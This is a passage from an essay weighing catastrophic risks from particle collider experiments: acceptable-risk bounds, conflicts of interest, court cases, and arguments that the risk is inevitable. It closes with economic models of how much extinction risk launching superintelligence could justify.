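Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and co-wrote the supernova paper, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent uses the result only to test whether the bound is reassuring enough by itself, though De Rújula would have been right if it were meant as a forecast. De Rújula's own paper had offered the bound because theory could not settle the matter, so he could not reply that theory puts the true risk far lower.

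**Benefits.** Critics also object that these limits ignore what people gain from an experiment. Kent grants that RHIC would advance basic science and might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, but he replies that people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. He also argues that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and RHIC's defenders had told the public that the risk was negligible.

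One objection to limits like 10⁻¹⁵ is that if governments applied them to everything, they might have to stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent calls this defeatism. He argues that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. If a policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people could reconsider it, but he wants to see specific examples first. He thinks people should accept that some experiments might have to wait or never happen.

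The possibility that a safety argument is flawed makes this objection harder to answer than he suggests. Suppose the argument for a collider has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the total risk over ten years below 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below one in 100 billion. If future lives are included, that chance would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸. More research can tighten a bound, but nobody knows how to show that an undiscovered mistake is so unlikely to matter. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore more practical for the physical bound, with its assumptions stated, than for the overall probability of disaster. The bound from the natural record already meets this limit for vacuum decay at RHIC, if the cosmic-ray argument holds.

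One argument for accepting some risk is that people do not live as safely as they can, and a species might likewise prefer an interesting existence to a slightly safer one. Kent calls this arguable, but says that saving lives is a more widely shared goal than any alternative. The comparison with risky pleasures is also weak, because a person who takes up mountaineering does not endanger the rest of the world.

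### Weighing knowledge against the loss

Richard Posner, an American judge, attempted a cost-benefit analysis of RHIC in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Johnson reports that the analysis suggested the collider was not worth even a small risk of destroying the Earth. In a later article, Posner accepted that the research benefited physicists but asked what the rest of society gained. He argued that, without a good answer, even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop paying for the research.

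One common answer is that basic research has benefits nobody can foresee. CERN's best-known example is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. According to *The Black Hole Case*, he wanted a way to handle the information for a project as large as the proposed LHC. But this benefit came from planning the machine, more than twenty years before its first collisions. It is evidence for funding large scientific projects, but not that the collisions themselves are worth a risk.

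A simple calculation shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the values assumed. Suppose a government would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe at which the knowledge gained would still be worth the expected loss, ignoring the cost of the machine.

| Value of the knowledge | Counting six billion living people | Counting 10¹⁷ future lives |
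|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.7 in 100 million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| $10 billion | 1.7 in 10 million | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $1 trillion | 1.7 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹² |

If only living people count, whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the value of the knowledge. A risk of 2 in 100 million is slightly too high for results worth $1 billion but easily low enough for results worth $10 billion. If future lives also count, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of about 17 million, and no plausible value for the knowledge offsets that reduction. *The Black Hole Case* argues similarly that, in law, a loss this large tends to outweigh even an enormous discount for its low probability.

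The right-hand column is misleading if the knowledge gained from an experiment could also save future lives. Suppose an experiment had one chance in a trillion of leading to a discovery that prevented human extinction, and the same chance of causing it. The two would cancel out, however many future people there might be. Kent says the chance of some very large benefit is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, but adds that an experiment could also lead to unforeseen harms. Someone who counts future lives therefore has to compare several tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

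A cost-benefit analysis also needs an estimate of the risk, but a bound gives only an upper limit. If the risk equalled the supernova bound, the expected loss of life from RHIC would be valued at $1.2 billion. At the theoretical estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵, it would be close to zero, even counting future lives. Disagreement about the physics can therefore affect the result as much as disagreement about values.

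The analysis should also consider running the experiment later. A delay postpones the knowledge without losing it and allows time to look for mistakes. But Johnson suspects that a laboratory could lose its political support and funding if it admitted delaying a collider because of a risk to the planet.

### Who decided about the colliders

The public debate about strangelets began in 1999 with a reply meant to reassure readers of *Scientific American*. Johnson recounts that the magazine had published letters from readers, including Walter Wagner, who feared that RHIC would make black holes, and had asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to respond. Wilczek ruled out black holes but added that the machine might make strangelets, and he compared the feared reaction to ice-nine. He called this disaster "not plausible" too, but it was new to reporters.

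Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Another member of the panel, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd while the review was under way. He said that ignoring the question would damage the laboratory's reputation, but investigating it would make it look legitimate. So at least two of the four had made their views public before the panel reported. Posner added that every member either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for theoretical work.

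CERN also had an interest, because it was planning its own heavy-ion experiments when De Rújula and his colleagues assessed RHIC, and a delay at Brookhaven might have led to one at CERN. CERN's management later chose the group that wrote the 2008 report on the LHC. Most of the group worked for CERN, although a committee of external scientists checked their work.

None of this shows that the physicists were wrong, and experts usually have opinions on a subject before anyone asks them to review it. But nobody outside the field set the standard the panels had to meet. Each panel judged how large the risk was and, at least initially, whether it was small enough, though only the first is a question of physics.

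### Agencies that assess their own risks

In a 2016 study, Johnson argues that American agencies should not decide how much risk is acceptable in their own experiments. He thinks the prospect of dying with everyone else gives experimenters too little reason for caution. He compares them to Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut who stayed on the upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch below. His choice added to the danger for the whole crew, including himself, but the others had not agreed to it.

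Physicists bear only a tiny share of a collider's risk to the world, but receive much of its benefit in discoveries and careers. Managers may also fear an immediate delay more than a disaster that would probably never happen. Johnson adds that people tend to neglect unlikely and unfamiliar dangers, and that experts are especially prone to overconfidence.

In an earlier case of experts keeping a decision to themselves, Arthur Compton's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The reactor ran safely, but Compton had known that a runaway reaction would be a disaster in the middle of a city, and he had not told the university's president, Robert Hutchins, a lawyer. He later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong."

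NASA's Cassini mission shows how an agency can produce a risk figure that is hard to believe. Cassini left for Saturn in 1997 with about 33 kilograms of plutonium, and its route passed close to Earth. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry at less than one in a million and predicted about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if it happened. That comes to at most 0.005 expected deaths. One critic thought 40 million people could die, which at the same probability would raise the maximum to 40 expected deaths.

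The estimate of less than one in a million assumed extraordinarily reliable navigation. NASA put the chance of an accident caused by software errors at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999, but weeks later NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units. That loss is good evidence that NASA could not rule out software mistakes with anything like the confidence it claimed. It does not refute the figure for Cassini, which was a different spacecraft, especially since an error would have had to send Cassini into the Earth.

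An outside regulator could remove some of this conflict of interest. In the 1990s, studies by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that the commission regulate the facilities of the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven. The proposal stalled, and Johnson found in 2016 that the department still regulated itself.

### The lawsuits

Opponents of both colliders went to court, but none of the cases that Johnson and *The Black Hole Case* describe led to a ruling on whether the risk was acceptable.

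| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1999 | To stop RHIC | No ruling on the risk |
| New York, 2000 | To stop RHIC until an environmental study was done | Dismissed because Wagner had already filed a similar suit |
| Zurich, 2008 | To stop the LHC | Blocked by CERN's treaty immunity in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency order against the LHC | Refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
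| Hawaii, 2008 | To stop the LHC until the US government studied its environmental effects | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction |
| Germany, by 2009 | To make the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | Unsuccessful, with an appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court pending in early 2009 |

In the Hawaii case, Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States was not involved enough in the LHC for the environmental law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", and thought the political process was the right place to settle it.

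Johnson explains why American law offers little help even when the laboratory is in the United States. The government can be sued only if it consents. One law allows some injury claims, but it excludes decisions that involve an agency's discretion and provides only compensation after the harm, which would be useless if nobody survived. The main law on agencies' conduct was written mostly for agencies that make rules or judge disputes. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before federal agencies ran very large experiments.

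Environmental law requires an agency to study the effects of a project, but not to choose the safest course. When opponents of Cassini sued in Hawaii in 1997, the judge found that NASA had considered the dangers as the law required, and said the court could not second-guess the agency's expertise.

### How a judge could weigh a dispute about physics

Courts can stop an activity before it hurts anyone. In 1946 an American appeals court stopped a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground near a railway. The judges accepted that a fatal landslide was unlikely, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". *The Black Hole Case* treats this as the closest precedent for a case against a collider. But a court that applied the principle literally would also have to stop the trains, because they carry some risk of death too, so it would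 still need a way to tell a serious danger from an imaginary one.

The usual rules for halting an activity before trial work badly here. An American judge can do so if the plaintiffs raise serious questions and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendants would from a delay. The end of the world easily outweighs any delay to research, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. The judge may have to decide this within days and cannot check the physics. Expert witnesses would not settle it, because nearly all of them would be biased by fear for their careers or their lives. Judges are also supposed to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but the only direct test of the danger is the experiment that the plaintiffs want to stop.

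Johnson therefore proposes that judges assess how likely the scientists are to be mistaken. A judge could ask:

- how new the underlying theory is
- how many steps the argument has and how reliable its data are
- how well earlier assurances in the field have lasted
- whether careers, loyalty or group pressure could have influenced the conclusion

By these standards, the first RHIC review would have looked weak, because the reviewers had an interest in the machine and soon withdrew their claim of a comfortable margin. The 2008 case for the LHC would have looked stronger, because it included separate arguments and outside scientists had examined it, though CERN's influence over the choice of authors would count against it.

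These questions help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed. They help much less in estimating the chance of disaster if it is flawed, which also affects the total risk. A judge could stop a harmless machine because its safety report was careless, or approve a dangerous one because its report was polished. Johnson is right that judges are usually more independent than a laboratory's own panel, but like people in general, they tend to neglect unfamiliar risks. He thinks Congress could guarantee judicial review for hazards that are catastrophic and irreversible, but expects that judges would have to claim this role for themselves.

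### Limits agreed in advance

A court usually hears a case when a machine is almost ready, and stopping it would waste years of work. Kent proposes that society agree on acceptable risk bounds much earlier, before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that researchers find out well in advance whether their experiment can meet them. He wants people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. He doubts that everyone would agree on one number, but he wants carefully argued positions to be available before a laboratory needs an answer.

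Setting the limit before estimating the risk would make it harder for a laboratory to choose a standard that its results already satisfy. Compton's reported threshold was just above the reported risk, so people could suspect that it was chosen to fit. Whoever set the limit would have to say whether it applied to a bound from observations or to the overall probability, including the chance of a mistake. They would also have to decide whether to count future lives, which changes Kent's limit by a factor of ten million.

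CERN claims that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, so assessors with no stake would be hard to find. Astronomers, statisticians and risk specialists could examine much of the argument, but some parts need people who know particle physics. Financial independence may matter less than freedom to disagree, since CERN supported Kent financially while he wrote his criticism of its panel.

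The proposed 100 TeV collider would be a good place to try setting a risk limit before anyone knows whether the machine would meet it. Its proton collisions are more than forty years away, and astronomers have not yet closed the gap in the evidence about stable, neutral black holes, so CERN's member states could set the limit now.

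## The argument that some of this risk is inevitable

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if people can refuse an experiment that exceeds it. Many defenders of risky research think refusing would be pointless or even harmful. Some say that every new act carries a chance of disaster, and others that asteroids are a bigger danger than colliders. Some expect another laboratory to run the experiment anyway, or warn that going without the knowledge would also be dangerous. People often combine these claims and call the risk inevitable, but the claims are independent and need different evidence.

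### Every new act carries some risk

At a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, someone proposed a rule for dangerous research. Yudkowsky argues in *Should We Ban Physics?* that it would ban every experiment that creates a new physical situation. On his reading, physicists could not even expose a rock to X-rays without showing that identical X-rays hit rocks all the time. The rule would also ban the LHC, because the collisions cosmic rays produce are equally energetic but not identical. The person who proposed the rule denied that it would ban so much.

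The philosopher Nicholas Shackel had already defended a principle with similar consequences in *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* (2008). He argued that nobody should take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future goodness. Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, replied that this would forbid people to try anything new, including a cure for a disease. In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), he added that it would even forbid him to publish his post, because doing so might set off an unlikely chain of events that ended in doomsday.

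Shackel agreed that his principle was too strong. He narrowed it to known hazards whose probability nobody knows, and counted a hazard as known if nobody could rule it out. Sandberg objected that he could then increase the number of known hazards, without learning anything about reactors, by spending an evening inventing theories in which, say, a fusion reactor destroys the world.

Sandberg illustrates the difficulty with an urn that holds ten black and ten white balls. A demon secretly changes the contents, and may have added red balls or even frogs. Once someone mentions frogs, people give them some probability, although they know no more about the urn than before. Sandberg suspects that talk of black holes at the LHC had the same effect. He thinks only experiments can bring such worries under control, because every ordinary draw makes frogs a little less likely. But experiments are a poor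 remedy if the feared outcome would kill everyone the first time it occurred.

The same disagreement came up at the Oxford conference. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008), Toby Ord argued that the safety case for the LHC might be flawed and that CERN should not switch the machine on. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord answered that his reasoning applied only to experiments that might end humanity, but when the reporter asked him for another example, he could not think of one. (He later told the magazine that his overall estimate of disaster at the LHC was between one in 10,000 and one in a million.)

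Mangano was right that people can be wrong about anything, but most mistakes could not lead people to overlook a way of destroying the world. The impossibility of zero risk is a good reason not to demand it, but people can still reject an experiment because its risk is too high.

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky criticizes the argument he heard at the conference on different grounds. He objects that its figures came "out of thin air", and that once people accept "maybe the analysis could be wrong" as a reason to stop, no physics paper can ever remove that reason. He would rather debate a general rule banning experiments whose safety is not absolutely certain, because people would then think of more past cases and consequences. He slightly overstates the problem, because independent arguments can make a fatal mistake less likely, though not impossible.

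An article in Physics World goes further and calls it folly to act on probabilities that do not come from sound principles and observed frequencies. But there are no observed frequencies for the first run of a new experiment. If the experiment also goes beyond tested theory, this rule would undermine the laboratory's claim that it is safe as much as its critics' claim that it is dangerous.

### A species that banned new experiments

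Yudkowsky also tries to state the best case for a ban. He supposes that every mathematically possible universe exists, an idea he takes from Max Tegmark, and that simpler universes perhaps count for more. In some of them, an intelligent species must have destroyed its world by accident, for example by combining substances for the first time. He then imagines one kind of species that avoids any experiment that might be new until it has improved its own intelligence enough to reason without error, and another that goes ahead. He asks which kind survives more often in the long run.

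The comparison is useful even if no other universes exist. People who do not yet know all the laws of physics can use it to ask how often such laws would contain a trap. Yudkowsky thinks it is not clear-cut whether a species that could really ban the experiments should do so, though he regards a ban as politically impossible for humans. Humans learned by mixing chemicals that doing so doesn't easily destroy the world.

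One commenter replies that traps of this kind should be rare. The fatal arrangement of matter would have to be one that nature never produces, and similar arrangements would have to be harmless. The laws of physics would need extra detail to single out that arrangement, so a universe with a trap would be more complicated than life requires. Another commenter agrees, but points out that it is easy to find conditions that only living things produce, such as a large object cooled below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space.

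This is a fair reason to expect few traps, but simple laws can have rare and violent effects that nobody built into them. A lump of purified uranium explodes only above a critical size, yet no separate law specifies that size. Similarly, the Standard Model predicts a false vacuum, though physicists did not add one to it.

Yudkowsky ends with what he calls a tougher question, which is whether you would advise an intelligent species to stop novel physics experiments between working out how to build transistors and building AI. The pause would not have to be permanent, since AI might be able to do the careful reasoning that the species could not.

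One commenter supports a pause, arguing that most science could wait a couple of thousand years while people first try known but unused ways to reduce existing dangers and improve their own reasoning. Another thinks the answer depends on how long humanity would have to wait for AI. A pause of five or fifty years might be worthwhile, but thousands of years of stagnation might not. A third points out that if Yudkowsky is right about AI, building one is much more dangerous than creating new physical conditions, so the pause would end with a riskier experiment than those it prevented.

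The claim that science can wait is persuasive for collider results, which nobody needs by a particular date. It works as a policy for all of physics only if people know which discoveries they will need and when.

### Smaller than the asteroid risk

Supporters of the dominant-risk argument accept that people could refuse an experiment, but see no need to refuse one whose risk is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a version called the asteroid test. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because some people might survive the impact, the risk of human extinction from such an asteroid may be as low as one in a billion a year. An experiment passes the test if it adds less risk than that or, in a stricter version, far less.

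In RHIC's safety evidence, the main supernova bound of 2 in a billion a year narrowly fails this test, while the tightest lunar bound passes by a factor of 500.

Kent does not see why one risk should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive is very likely to die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy if it argued that these deaths were negligible compared with all the others. He adds that people may be able to prevent asteroid impacts, so even the risk used for comparison may be avoidable. He acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the dominant-risk argument reasonable, and he does not dismiss it outright.

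A defender could reply that destroying the world is a smaller loss if humanity may be doomed anyway. This is true, but it usually makes little difference. If other dangers had a 20% chance of ending humanity, an experiment that destroyed the world would still destroy, on average, 80% of the future humanity would have had without those dangers. The added risk would be unimportant only if humanity had almost no chance of surviving the other dangers.

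The asteroid test also applies to each project separately. If 100 projects each add a risk of one in a billion a year, together they add about one in ten million, a hundred times the asteroid risk. With eight billion people alive, that means 800 expected deaths a year, even though every project is within the limit. The total grows even faster if each new project is allowed to add as much risk as already exists, including the risk from earlier projects. Each project could then double the total, so ten could raise it about a thousandfold.

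Johnson warns that people can shield experiments from challenge by manipulating how they frame the risk. The asteroid test would make this easy, because a laboratory could split one large project into ten smaller ones and claim an allowance for each. A single limit for all projects combined would prevent this, but someone would have to divide it among the laboratories.

Comparing risks is more useful for deciding where to direct effort. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008), Yudkowsky says that shutting down the LHC is not worth the money, time or political influence it would take, because he could use them against larger dangers, such as superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason for a campaigner to work on something else, but it does not excuse a laboratory, which can leave its own machine switched off without running a campaign.

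### Someone else will do it

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states a careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and policy can change which capabilities come first, but a neglected one would still arrive, either by an indirect route or because better tools had made it so easy that a tiny effort was enough.

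He describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, which may be true of Strumia's wave of a thousand Higgs bosons. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Bostrom also stresses that people who obtain a capability need not use it, so even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that someone will be able to run a dangerous experiment.

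Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of destroying the world, and there is a 90% chance that another laboratory will run it if the first one refuses. Refusing then lowers the risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 fewer expected deaths. The argument that refusing makes no difference works only if the other laboratory is certain to run the experiment, and to run it just as soon.

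Delay has value even if the experiment is certain to happen eventually. If the second laboratory runs it 40 years later, everyone gains 40 years in which the experiment can't kill them. Physicists can also use the time for theoretical applied science, which Bostrom describes as using simulations and established laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. Strumia's work on triggering vacuum decay is an example, and it may show what to avoid long before anyone has the equipment.

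The historical evidence for the prediction is mixed. Germany never built the atomic bomb the Allies feared, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research after a short pause, though under new safety guidelines.

Colliders are easier to stop, because they need years of public funding. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, when about a quarter of its tunnel was complete. It would have been nearly three times as powerful as the LHC, and more than thirty years later nobody has built a machine that matches it. Congress acted mainly because of the cost, not for the sake of safety, but the cancellation shows that one government's refusal can delay an experiment for decades. Since China has put off a decision on its own large collider, CERN could not easily defend a 100 TeV machine by saying that someone else was about to build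 one.

A more reasonable version of the argument is that a careful laboratory should run the experiment before a careless one does. This makes sense for research on diseases, where good containment can prevent an accident. But if the laws of physics make a certain collision fatal, it will be fatal however careful the laboratory is. Care would help only if the laboratory could approach the dangerous conditions gradually, recognise a warning, and then persuade everyone else to stop.

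### The danger of refusing knowledge

According to Reason, Mangano ended his talk at Oxford by saying, "Jeopardizing the future of scientific research would be a global catastrophe." Science has removed many threats to human life, and it may be the only way to remove some of those that remain. Refusing an experiment may therefore mean giving up the discovery that would have saved everyone.

A commenter replying to Shackel gives the example of the atomic bomb. In 1945 nobody could be absolutely sure that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but it led to technology that might one day be the only way to deflect certain asteroids, a benefit nobody had foreseen. The example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the same research made nuclear war possible. If large asteroids threaten humanity with extinction about once in a billion years, nuclear technology has made people safer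 from extinction only if the yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war is less than one in a billion, which few people would claim.

A commenter under *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* argues more generally that scientists usually detect a new phenomenon through small effects, before it becomes large enough to be dangerous. By studying these effects, they learn about hazards that would have existed anyway. For example, research on radioactivity helped people understand radon poisoning, and experiments with recombinant DNA helped them understand the risks of the gene mixing that happens in nature.

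Learning from each experiment before going further works for dangers that give a warning, but vacuum decay might give very little. In Strumia's simulation, the Higgs field levelled off at one beam strength and produced a growing bubble at a strength only about 11% higher. A laboratory that increased the strength in small steps might notice the field responding and stop, but one that overshot would have no chance to use what it had learned.

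The danger of forgoing knowledge favours a given experiment only if all of these are true:

- Humanity faces another danger that the experiment's results would help to remove.
- No safer research would provide the same help.
- The help would come too late if people waited until they could run the experiment more safely.
- The results would not create new dangers as large as the one they removed.
- The overall reduction in risk would be greater than the risk of the experiment itself.

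The last condition can be very demanding. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of providing the knowledge needed to prevent every large asteroid impact. If asteroids have a one in a billion chance of ending humanity each year, they have about a one in ten million chance of doing so in the next century. The experiment would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of that, or one in a billion, so it would make humanity safer over the century only if its own risk was lower. Waiting ten years would give up a tenth of this benefit, or one in ten billion. If ten years of research could reduce the experiment's own risk by more than that, it would be safer to wait.

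A larger danger would justify a larger risk. If something had a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, and the experiment had a one in a million chance of preventing it, the experiment could add a risk of up to one in ten million. But nobody knows whether a collider's chance of preventing such a disaster is one in a million or one in a trillion. Another commenter on Shackel's post claims that the LHC is at least 100 billion times more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, but gives no calculation.

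Shackel reaches a similar condition. If each week of running the LHC has a one in a billion chance of destroying everything, that week has to increase the total goodness of the present and future by more than a billionth. Sandberg thinks CERN may have done that much good. Shackel replies that only the machine's own additional contribution counts, and finds it incredible that one week could add so much. A week of collisions could perhaps meet his condition by making humanity very slightly more likely to survive, but someone would have to explain how. Shackel also doubts that a favourable average outcome is enough, and thinks that even a chance to double all goodness would not justify a 50% risk of losing it.

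A commenter under *Should We Ban Physics?* estimates how much risk the LHC would justify. The commenter supposes that all the science people could do before they improve their own intelligence would be worth a 10% chance of destroying the world. If physics makes up 10% of that knowledge, and the LHC provides 1% of the physics, the LHC would be worth a risk of up to one in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. Another commenter objects that a field's share of knowledge isn't the same as its share of the value, and guesses that high-energy physics does less than most science to reduce existential risk. The objection seems right. Science as a whole may be essential to human survival, but most of that benefit would remain if people gave up one dangerous experiment.

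### What people accept and what they should accept

People seem to accept risks of this kind, or at least let others take them. According to Kent, Pearl Buck's 1959 account of Compton's three-in-a-million gamble caused no controversy. A commenter under *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* claims that everyone knows the LHC's risk is greater than one in a million, yet nobody would do anything to stop it. The commenter compares this to refusing to pay a mugger who threatens an enormous but very implausible harm.

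It doesn't follow that people should accept these risks. Buck's readers learned about the gamble almost 14 years after the test, when they already knew they had survived it. Someone who ignores the mugger probably doesn't believe the threat, rather than believing it and accepting the risk. People's behaviour would be better evidence of what they find acceptable if they understood the risk, believed the figure and had a real opportunity to refuse. Even then, they could consent only for themselves, and the experiment would also endanger people who had refused and children too young to decide.

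## Accepting the risk for personal benefit

An experimenter may think the risk of an experiment worth taking even if people who never agreed to it object. Everyone alive today will die eventually, so a purely selfish person would lose only their remaining years if the world ended. If an experiment might extend or improve those years, a selfish experimenter could rationally accept an enormous number of expected deaths.

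### How much risk selfishness allows

Suppose someone expects to live another *L* years, and a successful experiment would add *g* years. The experiment also has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately. Refusing gives this person *L* years, and going ahead gives (1 − *p*)(*L* + *g*) years on average. Going ahead is better if:

(1 − *p*)(*L* + *g*) > *L*, so *p* < *g*/(*L* + *g*)

| Time left | Time gained | Highest risk worth taking | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
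|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1 hour | 3 in a million | 23,000 |
| 40 years | 1 year | 2.4% | 195 million |
| 40 years | 40 years | 50% | 4 billion |
| 1 year | 40 years | 97.6% | 7.8 billion |
| 1,400 years | 40 years | 2.8% | 222 million |

An extra hour of life would be enough to justify about the same risk as the limit Compton reportedly set during the war.

People with more time left have more to lose. To gain another 40 years, someone with 40 years left could accept a 50% risk, but someone with 1,400 years left should accept less than 3%. A civilisation that had greatly extended its members' lives should therefore be more careful. Someone with a year to live has little to lose, which could make the unilateralist's curse worse where many people can act alone.

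The formula counts only one person's years. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and an experiment has a 1.2% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise give the experimenter one extra year. The experimenter gains about six months on average, while everyone else loses nearly six months each, or about 3.8 billion years of life in total. If everyone received the extra year, each person would gain about six months on average. A selfish calculation can therefore support a policy that is good for everyone alive, but only if they all share the benefit.

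### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The fullest recent argument of this kind concerns superintelligence, not physics. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves if only the interests of people now alive count. This is a person-affecting view, on which an act is good or bad because of its effects on people who exist, not on those who might have existed. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

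Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a slowly rising risk of death each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many years of better health. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

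His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

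The general version also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is that risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an *m*₀ of 1/40 and an *m*₁ of 1/1,400. When *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, the condition reduces to the selfish threshold, with a gain of 1,360 years.

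The 97% depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The calculation also assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone succeeds. If such a launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing the longer lives and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after it would average 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77%.

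In reply to a critic, Bostrom said that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which a launch would increase life expectancy on the model's assumptions, not the level of risk that is acceptable. He said it leaves out many things that matter, including who receives the benefits. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Discounting, caution and waiting

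People may care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy is worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years is worth about 33. With this discounting, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%, on the formula in Bostrom's appendix. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person will not want to wait if life afterwards would be much better.

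Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses health economics research to model this with a curve on which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life. If lifespans were exactly 40 and 1,400 years, the curve alone would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

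Waiting matters more, because people don't have to choose between launching now and never. In the next model, safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when it reaches:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting loses more life than it saves. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%, without discounting.

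| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The accepted risks are very large. In the second row, a 32% risk means about 2.5 billion expected deaths. Waiting 50 years would reduce that risk to about 4%, but about 70% of the people alive at the start would have died by then. On a person-affecting view, the people born in the meantime do not make up for those deaths.

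With a 3% discount rate, the best delay in the second row rises from about 9 years to 15. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to about 6 years. The direction of each change is more reliable than the number of years, because nobody knows how quickly research would reduce the risk. In a post about a world with superintelligent AI, the mathematician Olle Häggström declined to offer a calculation because he thought the uncertainties were so large that it would only make his argument look more precise than it was.

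Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once people have a finished system to test. In several of his more detailed models, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly managed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become permanent. He finds that people should be willing to wait longer if medicine can extend their lives without superintelligence, just as the selfish threshold falls when *L* rises.

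### Wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 economics paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones considers how much risk greater wealth could justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of human extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. At ten times, the 1% risk of extinction cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

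How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, after accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction has an upper limit, as economists often assume, they should stop much sooner. In one version they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all.

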